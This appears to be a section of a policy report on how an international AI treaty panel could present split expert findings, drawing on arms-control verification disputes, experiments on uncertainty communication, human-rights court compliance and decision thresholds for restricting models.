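By the mid-1980s the administration's finding conflicted with much of its own scientific advice. Outside panels working for the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency had proposed a better correction. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, opposed the change because he considered seismic readings unsound for judging Soviet tests. The CIA adopted the new method anyway in January 1986, which lowered the estimates by about 20 percent (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon*). Some tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but most seismologists thought the excess was within the margin of error.

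Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied the whole pattern of tests and concluded that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. Livermore designed nuclear weapons and stood to lose work from a test ban, so its finding deserves some extra weight. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues estimated that the six largest explosions at the Kazakhstan site from 1976 to 1986 averaged 149.7 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed incorrect claims of cheating on the failure to allow properly for geology.

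On the other side, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* stressed that Soviet yields nearly doubled within a year of a change in method that had lowered the American estimates. A suspicious reader could conclude that the Soviets had noticed the more generous method and taken advantage of it. OTA had other explanations. Yields at the Kazakhstan site had risen in a similar way in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviets might have moved their larger tests there from the Arctic. The pattern was a fair reason for suspicion, but the suspicion depended on guesses about Soviet motives, which seismologists had no special ability to make.

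Congress learned much about this dispute from hearings, the press and OTA's study. The administration's official report to Congress explained it poorly, because "likely violation" combined a seismic estimate, a guess about Soviet behaviour and a standard of proof. If the administration had reported these separately, a senator could have accepted the seismologists' numbers and still asked for better verification.

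### Measuring the same explosion together

President Reagan wanted to verify yields at the test sites. American engineers had developed a method called CORRTEX, in which they lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortened gave an estimate of the yield. This estimate could also be wrong, because for a bomb near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance to the crushing point changed it by about 50 kilotons.

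Agencies also disagreed about this plan, though they divided differently. According to *Arms-Test Curbs Set Off a Dispute* (Gordon, 1986), the CIA called it technically flawed because it would not gather enough data, while the Energy Department worried that Soviet visitors would learn too much about American weapons. Other officials thought the CIA was asking for more than verification required.

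In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one explosion at the other's test site. CORRTEX, the method the United States preferred, put the American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation of the 150-kiloton limit. American officials said the test had been below the limit, and the Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismic stations had put it at 140. For the Soviet test on 14 September, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined measurements of two kinds of seismic wave and estimated 113 kilotons.

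The joint tests let American analysts compare their seismic readings with an independent measurement at the Soviet site, and then recalculate the yields of older tests. Combining several kinds of wave also reduced the uncertainty. If each method has a factor-of-two uncertainty and their errors are independent, three methods together have an uncertainty of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Averaging does not remove an error that all the methods share, so the site still needed calibration.

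The United States gradually softened its accusation. In February 1990 the Bush administration wrote only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. In June the two presidents signed new rules that gave each country the right to measure tests above 50 kilotons on site and to inspect those above 35. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major Soviet violation. It found the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight violations, and doubted that such violations had a military purpose. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, and it took effect that December.

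The committee handled the remaining uncertainty sensibly by asking the intelligence agencies what they could detect and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff how large a violation would have to be to matter militarily. It could then accept that nobody would ever be sure about slight violations. An AI treaty could divide the work the same way, with experts estimating how far above a threshold a model might be and states deciding how large an excess they could tolerate.

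Politics probably explains most of the delay in ratification. President Carter had withdrawn the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban on testing instead. Reagan and Bush opposed further limits, and a former Pentagon official wrote that some colleagues liked CORRTEX because it was useless for verifying a complete ban. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered a factor-of-two uncertainty good enough, but Reagan's demanded a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it attributed to CORRTEX. Van der Vink and Paine argue forcefully for this political explanation, but both had a stake in it. Van der Vink had directed the OTA study, which the administration attacked, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The Senate committee, which had no such stake, still thought the uncertainty alone justified negotiating stricter rules.

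### The flash over the South Atlantic

On 22 September 1979 an ageing American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light near the southern tip of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. If the flash came from a bomb, somebody had probably broken the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests. The main suspects were South Africa and Israel.

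The first assessments pointed to a bomb. According to doc.surf's *Vela incident*, the National Security Council reported in October that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in a low-yield nuclear explosion, although nobody had found radioactive debris; the council later changed this to "inconclusive". A document in the National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016) shows that a small panel of scientists working for the CIA also thought a nuclear test was likely.

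The White House then asked a larger panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to re-examine the data. In May 1980, the panel reported that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. Its main reason was that the satellite's two light sensors had recorded the second flash differently, in a way that did not match earlier nuclear tests. Its preferred explanation was that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

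Other government scientists rejected this. Alan Berman, research director of the Naval Research Laboratory, recalled in *The VELA Incident* (2019) that Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, had asked him for help. Berman's laboratory analysed underwater sound recordings and concluded that they were evidence of a nuclear explosion. The Defense Intelligence Agency also considered an explosion more likely than not. Government laboratories and contractors produced several further studies, including Los Alamos National Laboratory's *22 September 1979 Event Report Draft* (1979). After more evidence emerged in 1980, a senior intelligence official called the White House study a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations", according to the National Security Archive.

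The White House released a version of the Ruina report in the summer of 1980, while the dissenting studies stayed classified. The panel had worded its conclusion with some care, as "probably not" is a weaker claim than "no". Journalists soon learned that the Navy's scientists disagreed, but the public had no equally detailed statement from the scientists who thought a test probable, or from the panel about those scientists' underwater recordings. The National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006) later published declassified documents that showed how much the government's experts had disagreed.

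The United States accused nobody and imposed no penalties. A finding of a nuclear test would have been awkward for Carter. American law provided for cutting off aid to any country that exploded a nuclear device and was not a recognised nuclear-weapon state. Israel had just signed a peace treaty with Egypt that Carter had helped to negotiate. He was also trying to persuade the Senate that the United States could verify arms agreements. In February 1980, three months before the panel reported, he wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test.

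Carter's diary shows that he did not act on the view he thought his scientists were coming to hold. It doesn't prove that anyone told the panel what to conclude. Ruina and his colleagues were respected scientists, and the mismatch between the sensors was a real anomaly. The panel's answer made inaction much easier to defend, but Carter probably would have avoided accusing Israel even if the panel had called a test likely, because a light signal could not show whose bomb it was.

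Unlike the later comprehensive test ban, the 1963 treaty also set up no body that could examine the data or vote on an inspection, so other governments had to rely on what Washington released. The argument has continued. Space.com's *The Vela Incident* describes a 2017 study by Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer, who found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion and noted that the Ruina panel had never presented a model of how a meteoroid could have produced it. A treaty panel should have to test its preferred explanation as thoroughly as the one it rejects.

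### Aluminium tubes for Iraq

In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Such tubes could be rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. CIA analysts thought this was their purpose, partly because Iraq had ordered them secretly and demanded unusually precise dimensions. The government's main centrifuge experts, at the Department of Energy, disagreed. The tubes were narrower than the rotors Iraq had tested before 1991 and had thicker walls, and they matched the casings of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

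The experts agreed on most of the measurements but disagreed over what to infer from them about Iraq's intentions. News of the disagreement was slow to reach the top of the government. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence, the Director of Central Intelligence did not know every agency's view of the tubes until September 2002. Before then, he could have passed only the CIA's view to the president. Senior officials had already begun that month to cite the tubes in public as evidence of a nuclear weapons programme.

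The intelligence agencies wrote a formal estimate of Iraq's weapons in less than three weeks and issued it on 1 October 2002. Three days later they released a shorter public paper, which officials had begun drafting months earlier.

| | Classified estimate, 1 October | Public paper, 4 October |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes | Most agencies saw "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment effort. A note in parentheses gave the Energy Department's view that the tubes were probably not part of one | "Most" specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but "some" thought they were for conventional weapons |
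| The wider nuclear programme | The State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate to show a comprehensive effort to build a bomb | No mention of the bureau's view |
| Who dissented | Both departments, by name | No names |
| Where a reader found the dissents | In the opening summary, with more detail in an annex | In one clause about the tubes |

The dissents were easy to find in the classified text. The Energy Department's was in the same paragraph as the majority's judgment. The State Department's was in a box at the end of the summary, and the summary's first paragraph referred readers to it. But the Energy Department rejected only the tubes as evidence and still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A reader who counted agencies would have found only the State Department's bureau against that conclusion.

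In its 2005 report, the presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman criticized the Energy Department's position. It recorded a view inside the government that the position had made sense politically but not on the substance. A centrifuge expert who thinks the main piece of evidence is wrong should be asked how much the conclusion depends on it, and a treaty panel could require an answer in every concurring opinion.

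The public paper left out most of the information about the split. The Senate committee criticised it for omitting the names of the dissenting agencies and removing phrases such as "we judge", which had marked some statements as opinions. "Some" specialists might mean a few junior analysts, and ordinary readers could not know that they included the government's leading experts on centrifuges. Omitting the names therefore hid the best reason to take the dissent seriously. If a treaty panel published anonymous opinions, it would need at least to describe the expertise of the people who held them.

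Congress authorised the use of force within ten days of receiving the estimate, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. All members could read the classified text, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives read beyond its five-page summary. That summary contained both dissents, so a lack of time to read the annex does not explain why the dissents had so little effect.

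In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes. He attributed the rocket explanation to "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves", but did not mention that his own department's intelligence bureau had sided with the Energy Department. A month later, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. American investigators later found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and both the Senate committee and the Robb-Silberman commission concluded that the CIA had been wrong about the tubes.

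A clearer public paper might have changed some votes, but it probably would not have stopped the war. The Bush administration wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for several reasons, and the estimate also said, with far less dissent, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was wrong too. Neither inquiry found evidence that officials had pressured analysts into changing their judgments, though the commission was not authorized to examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

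The drafters could still have made the public version of the estimate much better with little effort by asking the Energy and State Departments to approve the sentences that described their dissents. A treaty panel will often have to publish a shorter text that leaves out dangerous details or a developer's secrets. Its dissenters should have the right to write their own part of that text and to say, without revealing the evidence, whether the omissions weaken their case.

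## How do decision-makers respond to divided findings?

The weapons disputes can't show how much the presentation of a split verdict affects decisions, because each government also had political reasons for what it did. Researchers can isolate this effect in experiments by giving similar people the same case, changing only how the experts' views are presented, and comparing the choices people make. Those choices are hypothetical, so it helps to check them against records of how governments respond to divided courts and committees. None of the studies below gave officials a divided assessment of an AI model, so any lesson for a treaty panel has to be extrapolated from other fields.

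### Words, numbers and a hostage rescue

Many intelligence officials dislike numerical probabilities because an estimate like "65 percent" can look more scientific than it is and might tempt a leader into rash action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this concern on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). About three-quarters were military officers, most of them around the rank of colonel, and the rest were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

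In one scenario, Islamic State was holding three American aid workers in a Syrian compound. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if they were, a special forces raid was "very likely" to rescue them alive. The others read 65 percent and 80 percent instead of those words. Everyone then rated their support for the raid, and for waiting for more information, on a seven-point scale.

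At Air University, 199 officials read only this case. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 when the odds were given in words and 4.52 when they were given in numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. At the National War College, 208 officials read several cases with odds from poor to good, and across these cases numbers made no significant difference to their support for acting. But in the same hostage case with the same odds, numbers lowered their support by 0.92 points, close to the drops of 0.81 at Air University and 0.98 among members of the public who took the survey online. The effect looks real for that case but may not hold for others. Among the public, it was strongest when the odds were middling, which is also when a panel is most likely to split.

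Friedman and colleagues left the cause open. One possible reason is that readers can multiply numerical probabilities. With a 65 percent chance that the hostages are there and an 80 percent chance of rescuing them if they are, the chance of success is 52 percent. "Likely" followed by "very likely" sounds much better than that.

A treaty panel should be careful in applying this result. In the experiment, acting meant a dangerous raid. For a minister, the drastic step might be to halt a company's training run, so numerical estimates could make governments slower to restrict a model and more willing to order another test. Waiting for that test would be sensible if it took a week, but not if it took six months. Participants also read a single estimate rather than two that disagreed, so the experiment shows how people respond to numbers but not how they respond to divided findings.

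A companion experiment suggests that using percentages could make the panel's own estimates less accurate. The officials at the National War College estimated the answers to 35 questions about world affairs, with some officials giving percentages and others choosing among seven phrases. Those who used percentages had error scores 14 percent worse on average, because they gave too many extreme answers. Among the better-performing half of the officials, the difference was not significant. Training may help the others. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

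### Two experts or one range

If some members of a panel put a probability at 10 percent and others at 50, the panel can report both figures or a range of 10 to 50 percent. Readers learn much the same from each, but may react differently. In three studies, Smithson (*Conflict aversion*, 1999) found that people generally preferred two sources that agreed on something vague to two equally believable sources that contradicted each other, and thought the contradictory sources less credible. When the outcome was bad, however, their preferences split almost evenly. A finding about a dangerous capability concerns a bad outcome, so the aversion to conflicting sources may matter less for a panel on AI.

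Insurers are a better comparison than the usual student volunteers, because their work involves setting prices based on expert forecasts. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals, mostly actuaries, what they would charge to cover a house against a loss of $100,000. Two modelling firms had estimated the yearly chance of the loss. In some cases both firms estimated 1 percent, in others both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 percent, and in others one firm was confident of 0.5 percent and the other of 2 percent. Each insurer priced three cases, one each for fire, flood and hurricane.

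| | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly premium, all hazards | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| Insurers who thought both firms competent: fire | 100% | 79% | 60% |
| Flood | 88% | 85% | 76% |
| Hurricane | 66% | 80% | 69% |

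Overall, insurers charged 4.5 percent more when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on a range, but this difference was not statistically significant. They charged less for fire risks when the firms disagreed, and that difference was just significant. An earlier survey of 78 French actuaries found higher premiums under disagreement, so the evidence is mixed.

Insurers charged more under both kinds of uncertainty than for an agreed 1 percent risk, which Cabantous and colleagues took as a sign that insurers dislike uncertainty. Simple averaging could also explain the higher prices. The average of 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, so an insurer who averaged the two figures would charge 25 percent more, which is almost exactly the increase for the range. The researchers checked their result against the simple average and still found higher margins, but the check was too lenient because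 they put the expected loss at $1,125, when 1.25 percent of $100,000 is $1,250.

The insurers' opinions of the firms are more useful to a treaty panel than the prices. When the firms disagreed about fire, 44 percent of insurers thought at least one of them had done poor work, compared with 15 percent when the firms agreed on a figure of 1 percent. Disagreement about hurricanes did not harm the firms' reputations, and about half of the insurers found it unusual for two firms to agree on an exact figure. Insurers have long records of house fires, whereas a hurricane forecast depends heavily on the choice of model. The groups had only 25 to 29 people each, but the pattern makes sense, because disagreement makes experts look incompetent when readers believe the question has a known answer.

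Judging whether an AI model has crossed a threshold is hard, like forecasting hurricanes, but a foreign ministry may not know that. A panel should therefore explain why the question is hard before it reports that its members disagree.

How people respond to conflicting figures and ranges also depends on whether they compare the two directly. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants saw a lottery's odds either as two conflicting figures, such as 25 and 75 percent, or as the range between them. They treated the two formats alike when choosing between a lottery and a smaller but certain sum. When they had to choose between the two kinds of lottery, they overwhelmingly avoided the one with conflicting figures.

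A government that receives one report in one format would probably treat two conflicting estimates as a range. Diplomats drafting the treaty, by contrast, have to choose the format. They may well ask for an agreed range, although it would hide the experts' disagreement and might not change what anyone does.

President Obama seems to have reduced a disagreement among analysts to a single number. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60 percent, while other analysts put it at 40, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and in other accounts he treated it as a coin flip. He ordered the raid anyway. This is only one case, which Obama described after the raid had succeeded, and it doesn't show whether he knew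 why the analysts differed.

Readers don't always give conflicting forecasts equal weight. Baillon and colleagues (2012) found that people gave extra weight to advisers who expressed certainty. A panel member who writes "98 percent" may therefore sway ministers more than a colleague who writes "30 to 60 percent", which gives members one more reason to exaggerate. In other experiments, people who saw conflicting forecasts made gloomier estimates than people who saw a range. They may have felt they had to believe one expert and chosen the worse forecast to be safe.

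### Does open disagreement cost trust?

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments, with 38,947 participants, that compared science messages mentioning some uncertainty with messages mentioning none. Disagreement among experts, or in the evidence, accounted for most of the negative effects. Numerical ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none. Judging by that summary, a panel should publish a range but not its dissents.

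The studies behind the summary give weaker support for that advice. Disagreement had negative effects in 17 of the publications in the review. In seven of those, the only such effect was that readers felt less certain or thought that scientists were less certain, which is the right reaction if a panel really is split. Only four found that readers trusted the message or its source less. Ranges also had a drawback in one of the older studies, where they made the source seem more trustworthy but less expert.

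Later work suggests the effects on trust are small. A meta-analysis of 71 experiments with almost 63,000 people found that disagreement lowered credibility by 0.08 standard deviations, which was not significant, and support for the message by 0.12. Technical uncertainty, the category that includes ranges, lowered support by 0.15, though that figure rests on only three results. Disagreement had a larger effect on how uncertain people thought the matter was, raising it by 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for technical uncertainty. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies of stated uncertainty and found no overall effect on trust in the source, with no effect in 23 of the studies.

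An average effect of zero can hide large reactions in opposite directions. In an experiment with 2,247 Americans, reported in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) found that disagreement did some harm on climate change but none on labels for genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that readers' existing beliefs also matter. They had expected a source that admits uncertainty to lose the most trust among people whose beliefs the evidence supports. By that reasoning, a government already convinced that a model is dangerous would be annoyed by a panel that reached the same conclusion but hedged it.

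Strong agreement among experts can also make some people less willing to support a policy. The 2020 review describes experiments by Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), who told people that 60, 80 or 98 percent of experts agreed on an environmental policy. More agreement raised support among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among those who did not, possibly because the agreement looked like collusion. Similarly, a state that thinks another country's companies or scientists control the panel might find a published dissent reassuring.

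### States and split judgments

The closest evidence on real governments comes from human rights courts. Naurin and Stiansen (2020), in *The Dilemma of Dissent*, studied the European and Inter-American Courts of Human Rights, which can order a state to remedy a violation but have little power to enforce their orders. For the Inter-American court, they used a database of 181 judgments. They counted each ordered remedy separately, because judges may dissent from only some remedies and states often carry out only some. At both courts, states were significantly less likely to comply with a ruling when a judge had dissented from it.

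Naurin and Stiansen argue that an international court depends on people inside the country, such as campaigners, officials and local judges, to press for compliance, and that a dissent weakens their case. A dissent also gives their opponents something to quote. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the United Kingdom over its ban on prisoners voting, with 5 of 17 judges dissenting. In a later debate, a member of the House of Lords cited the dissents and called them far more convincing than the majority's view. In 2015 Italy's Constitutional Court listed dissenting opinions among the signs that a judgment of the European court might not bind Italian judges.

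Many courts in continental Europe keep their disagreements secret. Naurin wrote in *The dilemma of dissent*, a short account of the study in The Loop, that the results give them good reasons to do so.

Politically hard cases both divide judges and meet resistance from governments, so governments can comply less often with split rulings even if dissent itself has no effect. Suppose half of a court's cases are hard. Its judges split on 50 percent of the hard cases and 10 percent of the easy ones. Governments comply with 40 percent of the hard rulings and 80 percent of the easy ones, regardless of the vote. They will then comply with 47 percent of the split rulings and 66 percent of the unanimous ones, a gap of 19 points.

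Naurin and Stiansen found the same pattern in several statistical models, which makes this less likely to be the whole story, but they acknowledge that they can't establish the cause. Nobody can measure fully how hard a case is. The bias could also run the other way. Judges who expect defiance may work harder to agree, as the US Supreme Court reportedly did before it ruled unanimously against school segregation in 1954. The unanimous rulings would then include some of the hardest cases, and a simple comparison would understate the harm that dissent does. (Unanimity didn't secure obedience then either. Most schools in the South were still segregated ten years later.)

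Experiments can isolate the effect of a split court, because the researcher decides at random who reads about one. In a 2009 survey experiment by Zink, Spriggs and Scott, people were less willing to support US Supreme Court decisions when the justices had split. Salamone (2014) found that the effect may be limited to issues that attract little attention. It may therefore not apply to a finding that a leading AI model had crossed a threshold, which would attract a great deal of attention.

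Courts also differ from panels because their judgments bind the state whatever the vote, so lower compliance is a failure. A panel's finding is evidence, and a 6-to-5 vote may be weaker evidence than an 11-to-0 vote, so a government that does less after the closer vote may be reading the report correctly.

### Committees that only advise

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more like a treaty's decision body. Its outside committees vote in public on questions such as whether a new drug is safe and effective enough to approve, but the agency makes the decision. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in the *Milbank Quarterly*, examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's final action went against the committee's recommendation 22 percent of the time, and more often when the committee was less united. In three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the committee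 had advised.

An agency that rejects a committee's recommendation after a close vote may be responding to the data rather than the vote. The FDA's own scientists study the same trial data as the committee, so poor data will divide the committee and also make the staff doubt its recommendation, even if nobody at the agency looks at the margin. To separate the effect of the margin from the effect of the data, researchers would need to know what the staff thought before the vote.

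Most states in an AI treaty would have no such staff, so the vote might influence them more than it influences the FDA. Or they might follow whichever ally has the expertise.

### How the formats compare

In the table, "E" marks an entry based on evidence, along with the kind of people or states the evidence came from, and "I" marks an inference.

| | Do readers understand it? | Do they notice the split? | Do they trust the source? | Do they act on it? |
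|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agreed answer | Yes, but not how firm it is (I) | No (I) | Yes, until a dissent leaks (I) | More often than on a split ruling, cause unclear (E: states and courts) |
| Calibrated terms without numbers | Poorly (E: public in 24 countries) | Only if a phrase like "low agreement" survives editing (I) | Probably (I) | More readily than with numbers in one case (E: officials) |
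| Range of probabilities | Better than words alone (E: public, for single terms with numbers) | Usually not (I) | Little average loss (E: public) | Much as with two conflicting figures (E: insurers) |
| Separate opinions | Depends on length and clarity (I) | Yes (E: public) | Little average loss, but more if readers expected agreement (E: public, insurers) | Less often than on a unanimous ruling, cause unclear (E: states and courts) |
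| Every member's estimate, with reasons | Probably well by specialists, less well by ministers (I) | Yes (I) | Probably as for separate opinions (I) | Not known, but confident members may get too much weight (E: experiment participants) |

No format does well on every criterion. Separate opinions make the split hard to miss and seem to reduce trust only slightly. Their main danger is that a government that didn't want to act can quote them to justify inaction. A single answer avoids this only while the dissenters stay quiet, as the dispute over the Douma attack showed. Among the weaknesses backed by good evidence, the most serious is that of calibrated terms, such as "likely", used without numbers. It is also the easiest to fix.

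Some of this evidence should apply to diplomats better than the rest. The officials in the hostage experiment do similar work, but 87 percent of those at the National War College were American. Each also decided alone, whereas a diplomat acts on instructions and has to bargain with others. Insurers are used to expert forecasts, but they had no reason to want one modelling firm to be right. A government that hosts the AI model's developer does have a reason to favour one side, so the finding that insurers treated a conflict much like a range is probably the least safe to apply to a treaty.

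The court records involve real governments with a motive to resist. I expect dissents to help opponents of a panel's findings under an AI treaty, as they helped opponents of court rulings, though the size of the effect could be quite different. The studies of the public matter mainly where voters or parliaments put pressure on ministers. Culture may also matter. In the meta-analysis of 71 experiments, stated uncertainty lowered credibility in countries whose people tend to dislike uncertainty and had no effect elsewhere, but most of the data for the first group came from one study.

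A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could write one invented finding about an AI model, with five experts divided three to two, and show it to each official in one of the five formats in the table. They would ask how many experts thought the model had crossed the threshold, how much the official trusted the panel, and whether the official would restrict the model, wait or order another test. If answers varied as much as they did in the hostage case, about 70 officials per format, or 350 in all, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one at Air University. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 1,400 officials in all, fewer than the 1,894 participants in Friedman's 2025 study.

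## What rule lets states act on a divided finding?

A government that receives a report from a panel split three to two still has to decide whether to restrict the model, and either choice could be a mistake. It can use a short calculation to work out how sure it needs to be before restricting the model, and when the experts' disagreement affects that choice.

### The action threshold

Let *C* be the cost of restricting a model that has not crossed the capability threshold, such as lost sales, delayed research or ground lost to a rival. Let *L* be the loss from failing to restrict a model that has crossed it. If the probability of a crossing is *p*, restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *pL*. Restricting is the cheaper choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

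*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of *L* to *C*, so states can set it by judging how many times worse a missed crossing would be than a needless restriction, without putting a price on an epidemic. The table applies the rule to the five experts from the earlier example, who put the probability at 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.10.

| If a missed crossing is | Action threshold | Experts whose estimate supports a restriction |
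|---|---|---|
| as bad as a needless restriction (*L* = *C*) | 0.50 | A, B and C |
| 4 times as bad | 0.20 | A, B and C |
| 19 times as bad | 0.05 | All five |

At a ratio of 19, a government doesn't need to know which expert is right, because even Expert E, who is 90 percent sure that the model has not crossed, gives an estimate that supports restricting it. The disagreement matters only when the estimates fall on both sides of the action threshold. For these five experts, that happens when *L* is between a ninth of *C* and nine times *C*. If states agree that a missed crossing would be at least ten times as bad as a needless restriction, they don't need to agree on the exact ratio.

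When the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, a government has to decide how much to trust each camp. If it trusts all five experts equally, it should compare their mean estimate, 0.56, with the threshold, because expected costs are averages. At a ratio of 4, it should therefore restrict the model. To justify leaving the model unrestricted, it would have to be about 90 percent sure that D and E's camp was the one to trust.

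The formula assumes that a restriction is fully effective and that *L* is the net loss, which is the gross loss minus the cost of restricting a dangerous model. If *L* is instead the gross loss, and a restriction costs *C* whether or not the model has crossed, the threshold is *C*/*L*, or 0.25 instead of 0.20 in the second example.

### States that count the costs differently

A needless restriction mostly harms the state that hosts the developer, while a catastrophe could harm everyone. Suppose the home state would lose 100 units from a needless restriction and another state would lose 10, and each would lose 200 from a missed crossing. The home state's action threshold is then 100/300, or 33 percent, and the other state's is 10/210, or about 5 percent. If both accepted Expert D's estimate of 15 percent, the other state would restrict the model and the home state would not. More evidence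 about the model might not resolve this, because the states already agree on the probability and differ only in what they would lose from a needless restriction.

Payments between the two states might help by giving them the same threshold. Together, the states face a cost of 110 and a loss of 400, so their joint threshold is about 22 percent. If the other state paid the home state 45 units whenever a restriction proved needless, each would bear a cost of 55 and have that same threshold. A treaty fund that compensates developers for false alarms would work the same way. However, it would also give developers a reason to exaggerate their losses, so the treaty would need to fix the compensation formula in advance.

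Differences in values also affect whether states will accept an expert body's verdict. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts that would decide when states can safely relax limits on AI. Finke expects that governments might reject the council's view because they weigh the risks differently, for instance by caring more about unemployment than about AI systems that escape control, or because they are more or less cautious. States that foresee this could see the council as a limit on their sovereignty and refuse to join. One remedy is to give the council narrower questions. Having a panel report probabilities and leave *C* and *L* to the states partly achieves this.

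### Who has to prove what

Legal standards of proof set an action threshold by fixing how strong the evidence must be. "More likely than not" means a threshold of 50 percent, which makes sense if a needless restriction and a missed crossing are equally bad. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means 95 percent, it suits cases where a needless restriction is 19 times as bad as a missed crossing. That standard is sensible for sending someone to prison but too strict for asking a company to run another test.

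A burden of proof settles which side loses when the evidence falls short. If states have to show that a crossing is more likely than not, three of the five experts think the evidence is strong enough. If the developer instead has to show that the chance of a crossing is below 5 percent, none of the five thinks it has done so, even though their estimates haven't changed.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If states bear it, a developer can gain by refusing tests or handing over data late. Putting it on the developer removes that advantage, and the developer is better placed to provide evidence because it has the model and knows most about it. But nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, since better scaffolding might always bring it out. A fairer burden would be to pass a fixed set of tests in which outside specialists try to draw out the model's full abilities.

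Some draft treaties already put the burden of proof on those who want to develop advanced AI. The preamble of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would allow human-level AI only once "the international community is confident" that it can be controlled, but doesn't define how confident the community must be or who must share that confidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have states assume that anyone who trains a model beyond the agreed limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence, meaning AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. States would then not have to argue about the purpose of the training, as American agencies argued about the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes.

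### Acting on a minority view

The European Communities, the EU's predecessor in trade law, banned meat from cattle treated with certain growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO, whose rules require food safety measures to be based on a risk assessment. The first panel to hear the case compared the scientific conclusions implied by the ban with those in the studies and found that they did not match.

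In its 1998 EC-Hormones ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected such a strict test. It held that a risk assessment may set out a minority view as well as the mainstream one, and that a responsible government may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". The assessment must still reasonably support the measure, and each case depends on its facts. A government has more room to rely on a minority view when the danger is life-threatening and appears clear and imminent. In a 2008 ruling on the same dispute, the Appellate Body also required the minority's science to be reputable.

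Three other parts of the ruling would suit a treaty on AI. A risk does not have to reach a minimum size before a government may act on it. A government may rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation, which would help states that can't test models themselves. The assessment should also cover risk "in human societies as they actually exist", not only in the laboratory. AI experts often disagree about how test results carry over to the real world.

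The Appellate Body still upheld the finding against the European ban because, according to the University of Reading, the scientific studies had not looked specifically at residues in meat from treated cattle. A dissent about an AI model could fail in the same way if it showed that AI systems in general can help with biological weapons, but not that this model can.

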